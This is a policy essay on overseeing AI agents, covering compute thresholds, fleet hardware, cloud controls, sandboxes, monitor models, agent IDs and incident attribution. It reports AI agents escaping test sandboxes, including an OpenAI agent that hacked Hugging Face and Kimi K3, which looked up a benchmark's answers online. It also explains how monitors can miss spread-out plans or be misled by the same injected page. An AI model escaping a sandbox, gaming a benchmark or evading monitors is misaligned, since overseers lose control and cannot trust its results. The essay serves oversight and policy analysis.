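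The definition of an incident matters as much as the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the computing threshold. But for most kinds of incident, the law also requires death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, so a hack that caused none of these might not have counted whatever the model's size. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to make it stricter.

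### Computing used after training

A threshold based on training compute also leaves out any capability an agent gains from working longer. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, tree search brought an 8-billion-parameter model within two points of one almost nine times its size, with no further training. LawAI, commenting on a draft report for California, warned that distillation and extra computing at run time could make models below a threshold worth regulating.

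Counting operations per task would not solve the problem, because each task uses so few. The 50-step coding task from earlier sections would take Kimi K3.1 Pro about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting attention, so a user could run five billion such tasks before reaching 10²⁶ operations. A million agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, would take about 110 days to reach that total with their output alone. A limit on the computation used to run models could therefore detect very large fleets of agents, but not one dangerous agent operating alone.

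Another proposal, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), would restrict all the computing a company spends on improving its models, so that the company could not avoid the limit by splitting the work into several smaller runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would cover a model that reached a low loss with little computing. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that loss does not reflect the skills models gain from reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

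Maldonado proposes that a federal agency define frontier models by their abilities and update the definition regularly. This fits the purpose of the laws better, but a developer can't know a model's abilities for certain before training it. The European Commission can already change its threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

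### How many accelerators a fleet needs

Even if anyone can run one agent, running very many at once still takes a data centre. The number needed is

accelerators = agents running at once / agents served per accelerator.

An H100 running Llama-3.1-8B can serve seven agents with 68,000 tokens of context each. Epoch AI's estimates of token supply, which cover about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, give a rough figure for Kimi K2.6, a larger model. Epoch AI puts total chip sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, so 40 percent is about 8 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the token supply by 8 million, and assuming that each agent writes 50 tokens per second, shows that each H100-equivalent can serve 15 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each, or 1.25 agents with 128,000.

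| Model and context | Agents per accelerator | One agent | A thousand | A million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 68,000 tokens | 7 | 1 | 143 | 143,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens | 15 | 7 | 67 | 67,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens | 1.25 | 7 | 800 | 800,000 |

A single agent with Kimi K2.6 needs seven H100s because the model's trillion parameters take up 500 GB at 4 bits. The last row is probably an overestimate, since Epoch AI's estimates leave out caching between calls. Agents that often wait for tools would need fewer accelerators in every row, because other agents could use the accelerators during the wait.

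A thousand agents running the small model would fit on 18 servers with eight accelerators each, which would draw about 150 kilowatts including cooling. A company could rent these servers without attracting much attention. A million agents would draw about 145 megawatts, and their operator could hardly hide the purchase of the chips or the connection to the power grid. The operator could instead spread the agents over a million laptops, but would first need to gain control of them.

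Even so, the 143,000 accelerators that a million small agents would need are only about 0.9 percent of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPU accelerators with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so this fleet would need about a week of one supplier's shipments. Any authority that relies on counting chips would therefore have to track nearly all of them.

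The companies that train the largest models already have the hardware to run large fleets of AI agents. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a forecast that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it. Someone who stole the model's weights would not have those computers.

### Controls on chips and cloud access

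Training takes far more hardware than running a few agents. An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed does about 400 trillion operations per second, so a three-month training run needs about 32,000 of them for 10²⁶ operations and about 3,200 for 10²⁵.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Such controls can limit how much computing power a country has in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei centre could still run far more than a thousand agents.

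Customers who cannot buy accelerators because of export controls may be able to rent them abroad, a gap that only cloud companies can close. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. A cloud company knows who is paying and how many accelerators they use, but it doesn't normally read what runs on them. It might notice 3,200 accelerators running for three months, but not eight running overnight, because that looks like ordinary use.

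More efficient training weakens these controls too. BackslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large clusters may already be out of date, because a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot of computing. If a leading model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods cut this to a third, repeating it would still take 10²⁶. His figures are guesses, but whether monitoring large clusters works depends on how much computing a dangerous ability needs, and that amount keeps falling.

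### Which checks weaken as agents get smaller

Model providers can read requests, refuse them and ban accounts, but users can avoid these controls for any task that a model on their own machine can do. The controls are currently weakest for short texts and simple automation, and strongest for tasks that only the best proprietary models can do, such as the attack in the institute's test. Withholding a model works even if the model needs little hardware, as long as nobody steals the weights, but it becomes pointless once an open-weight model can do the same things.

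Some laws apply only to developers who train a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power. These laws cover fewer capable models as training methods improve, because developers can then train such models with less computing power. A shift to running agents on laptops does not affect the threshold, which applies to training. Lawmakers can lower it, but the laws would then cover more developers. Wherever it is set, the laws regulate developers, so they have little effect on a model's users once its weights are public.

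Chip and cloud controls work best against very large training runs and fleets of around a million agents, because both need tens of thousands of accelerators or more. They do little about a single agent or a thousand small ones. A capable agent that is too large for a laptop but fits on one rented server is an intermediate case. Its user doesn't depend on a model provider but still depends on a cloud company, which may become the only business able to notice the agent.

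## Oversight of agents that run on their owner's hardware

When an agent and its model both run on a laptop or a private server, no provider receives the context, and only the owner can refuse a request. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, considered this case when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They proposed three ways to find out what agents do: identifiers that tell others they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They expected the companies that serve agents to carry out most of these measures, but warned that a malicious user could run a downloaded agent to avoid detection.

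Oversight on the device depends entirely on the owner. Other people can act before the developer publishes the model, when the agent uses someone else's service, or after the agent has caused harm.

### Before the developer publishes the weights

The developer is the last party that can change every copy of an open-weight model. Moonshot AI made such a change to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

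Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
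| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

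Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On this test, the original model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version does not. Attackers can still use DeepSeek's model, so removing hacking ability protects people only if other developers do the same.

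The developer has to filter the data, and has to train a second version if it wants to measure the effect. Defenders may also lose a useful tool, since finding flaws is part of fixing them. An owner can restore the skill by training the model further on the missing material, but with a model of this size that takes data-centre hardware. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives less protection, because users can quickly remove such safeguards from open weights, as the news site Forkast points out.

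Governments can test a model before its release, as American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. An attacker with their own hardware can keep trying, and at that rate would need up to a billion tokens per success.

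The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. The tests gave defenders a warning but did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights afterwards.

Licence terms are easy for a developer to write, but they restrain only people who obey them. K3's licence sets conditions based on a company's revenue, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026), so it mainly protects Moonshot's business. A licence could also forbid misuse, but Moonshot cannot see who runs a downloaded copy or what they do with it.

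### On the owner's device

An owner can limit which folders, accounts and commands an agent may use, run it in a sandbox and keep a log. An employer can do the same for its employees' agents. These controls usually take few resources. For example, the text log of a 50-step coding task takes up about 0.4 MB of disk.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an *oversight layer*, which consists of software that detects when someone should intervene and a way for them to do so. The layer can reject an action, ask the owner for missing information, or record that the owner approved a step. It is useful even if nobody else has one, whereas agent identifiers help only if others recognise them.

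An agent that can read passwords and access tokens can be tricked into revealing them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people. The owner signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, and also approves important actions individually. A record links every action to the key and the person who authorised it. A malicious web page could still make the agent misuse its permissions, but could not obtain a copy of the key.

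Sandboxes can fail too. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face escaped its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in software that stores code packages. A more capable agent therefore needs a stronger sandbox, even if its owner means no harm.

Controls on the device protect owners from their own agents, but an owner who means to harm others can switch them all off and delete the log.

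### The price of a monitoring model

Fixed rules cannot recognise every harmful action, so an owner may want a second model to monitor the agent. The cost depends mainly on how much the monitor reads. If the agent in the 50-step coding task writes 250 tokens per step, running it costs $2.11 at June 2026 Opus prices with caching. The table shows the cost of a monitor that writes a ten-token verdict after each step, excluding its own instructions.

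| Monitor | Cost per task | Share of the agent's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same price per token, reads the whole context at every step | $1.81 | 86% |
| Same price per token, reads only the new text at every step | $0.50 | 24% |
| A twentieth of the price, reads the whole context at every step | $0.09 | 4% |

A monitor that reads everything the agent reads needs nearly as much computation as the agent if both run on the same model, because most of an agent's computation goes to processing input. Reading only the new text takes much less, but the monitor may then miss a plan spread over several harmless-looking steps. Using a small model as the monitor reduces the computation further, though it may not correctly interpret what a more capable agent is doing.

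Memory is the main problem with running a monitor on a laptop. The local agent described earlier already uses 13.7 of the laptop's 16 GB, and a second copy of its model, acting as the monitor with a separate cache, would take another 8.3 GB. The monitor would also need more than a minute to read a full context. Energy is a smaller problem because the monitor writes so little. By the SIMPLE law, a monitor of the same size would use about 11 percent as much energy as the agent over the 50-step task.

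The harness could avoid the extra memory by asking the agent's own model the safety question at the end of the existing context. The model can then reuse its cache and process only the question. However, a web page that has misled the agent may well mislead the same model when it acts as a monitor.

Human review is the slowest kind of monitoring. The 98,200 tokens of the coding task are about 74,000 words, which would take a person about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. An owner can realistically approve only a few important actions, such as payments or messages to strangers.

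### Where the agent uses other people's services

An agent that runs on its owner's hardware still needs services run by others to buy something, send an email or post a comment. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that these services set conditions for the agents that use them. A bank, for example, could accept instructions only from agents with an identifier the bank trusts. Such conditions don't affect an agent that only sorts its owner's files.

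*Infrastructure for AI Agents* separates the parts of such a system. *Identity binding* verifies who a person or company is and links them to the agent, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. *Certification* attaches claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. An *agent ID* uniquely identifies one running agent, and the owner's identity and the certificates can be attached to it. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only when the law requires, so the service does not have to see it.

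An ID helps most when an agent causes trouble in several places. In a scenario from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. One service can cancel the agent's access token and block its internet address, but the agent can still move to new services. If all the services check the same ID, they can refuse the agent as soon as one reports it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should cover only specific tasks and expire after a set time, and that the agent should not be able to transfer them.

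An identifier is only as reliable as the party that issues it. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its name, skills and other details. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party verifies these cards, so a malicious operator can write anything on them. Outside certifiers are not always more reliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the privacy seal TRUSTe, whose holders were less trustworthy than websites without it. Certifying the companies that make or host agents also achieves little if many users modify agents and run them themselves.

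Certification does not have to be expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, automatically issues free certificates for secure websites, and *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a similar service for agents. The owner of a local agent could then get an identifier without depending on a large provider. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes that agents manage their own identities and verify one another without a central authority. Such an identity can show that the same agent has returned, but does not by itself reveal who is responsible for the agent.

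The larger drawback may be the loss of privacy, because a record of what a personal agent does is largely a record of its owner's life. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies selling agent-identity systems treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. It argues that an agent can be accountable without revealing its owner to everyone it deals with. Its example is China's national agent-identity system, which uses split knowledge, dividing identifying information so that no single party holds all of it.

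An owner can leave out the identifier and have the agent use a website as a person would. Tests meant to tell people from software are unreliable. A service can demand proof of identity for risky actions, but an agent might forge or steal the documents. Services could also encourage identification by giving identified agents simpler interfaces and higher usage limits. In 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warned that this incentive would weaken once agents could use ordinary websites well, which many agents can now do.

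### Attackers who ask nobody's permission

An attacker's agent breaks into a system instead of requesting access, so the victim's own security has to stop it, not identifiers. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI agents had increased since September. The NCSC found that attackers combine software originally written to test a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It also found that the agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

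The NCSC found that these agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier. This is the best evidence that defenders can cope with agents that no provider oversees, because good security works whoever runs the agent and whatever model it uses. But the evidence covers only attacks that the NCSC knew about, and it does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to proprietary ones.

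Every organisation that could become a target faces more risk. According to the NCSC, an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

### After an agent has caused harm

When an agent causes harm, victims and investigators first have to find out whose it was. If a provider runs the model, its logs can help. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes placing a distinctive signal, such as an invented reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. An authority then asks the provider to search its logs from that time for the signal, and a match identifies the account. If the operator filters out such codes, the authority can instead use features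 the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone.

The method also works for open-weight models hosted by a company, but Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run entirely on their operator's own hardware. Nobody but the operator has a log of those agents' model calls.

Investigators can still use the traces that a human attacker would leave, such as accounts, network traffic and payments. Chocron and colleagues consider these methods good enough for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the company could reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The source became clear only when its investigation was linked to unusual activity that OpenAI had discovered. If the agent had run on its owner's hardware, there would have been no provider to notice that activity.

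Incident reports could help services recognise an agent that has already caused harm elsewhere. California's reporting duties apply only to developers, so these reports would have to come mostly from victims and services, who may know what happened but not which model was involved.

Liability gives careful owners a reason to cooperate. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that courts could consider whether an owner used identifiers and other visibility measures. A similar rule already exists for American health data, where following security standards can reduce fines. The owner pays for keeping the records and perhaps for insurance, and the victim pays for a lawsuit. An owner who is anonymous, abroad or bankrupt may pay nothing. If an agent had no owner and earned the money for its own computing, there would be nobody to hold liable.

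Some harm can be reversed without finding the owner. A bank can cancel a payment and a company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall a leaked document.

### For and against local and open-weight agents

Critics of open weights argue that the developer cannot undo a mistake once people have downloaded the model. A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can restrict it for everyone the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best ones and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. If the lag stays that short, withholding a dangerous proprietary model gives defenders only a few months to prepare.

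Open models are already useful to attackers, according to Lawfare. It cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with American models released one to two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

Supporters point out that central oversight has its own risks. A provider that can read an agent's context for signs of crime can also read medical records and political messages, and a government can demand access to them. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses this problem at length, although its purpose is to make agents easier to observe. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, users would depend on those companies even if the agents served them badly, for example because they speak a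 less common language.

Open weights also allow outsiders to examine a model. The American and British institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 before its release, because of how it was hosted. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the rest, and the developer cannot replace the model under test without the testers knowing. As Moonshot points out, open models also help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, though attackers can use the same models to find flaws in that software.

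The two sides' strongest arguments mostly concern different models. Privacy and independence matter most for small models on personal devices, and these models so far have limited ability to do serious harm. The danger of skilled hacking is greatest with models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which need a server that few individuals own. There is therefore a good case for leaving small local agents largely alone and concentrating tests and data removal on the largest open models before release. But small models will not stay this limited, because models that run on gaming cards have trailed the best ones by only 6 to 12 months. Developers and governments would have to repeat the tests on small models as they improve, and potential targets have about 6 to 12 months to fix the weaknesses that attackers already exploit.
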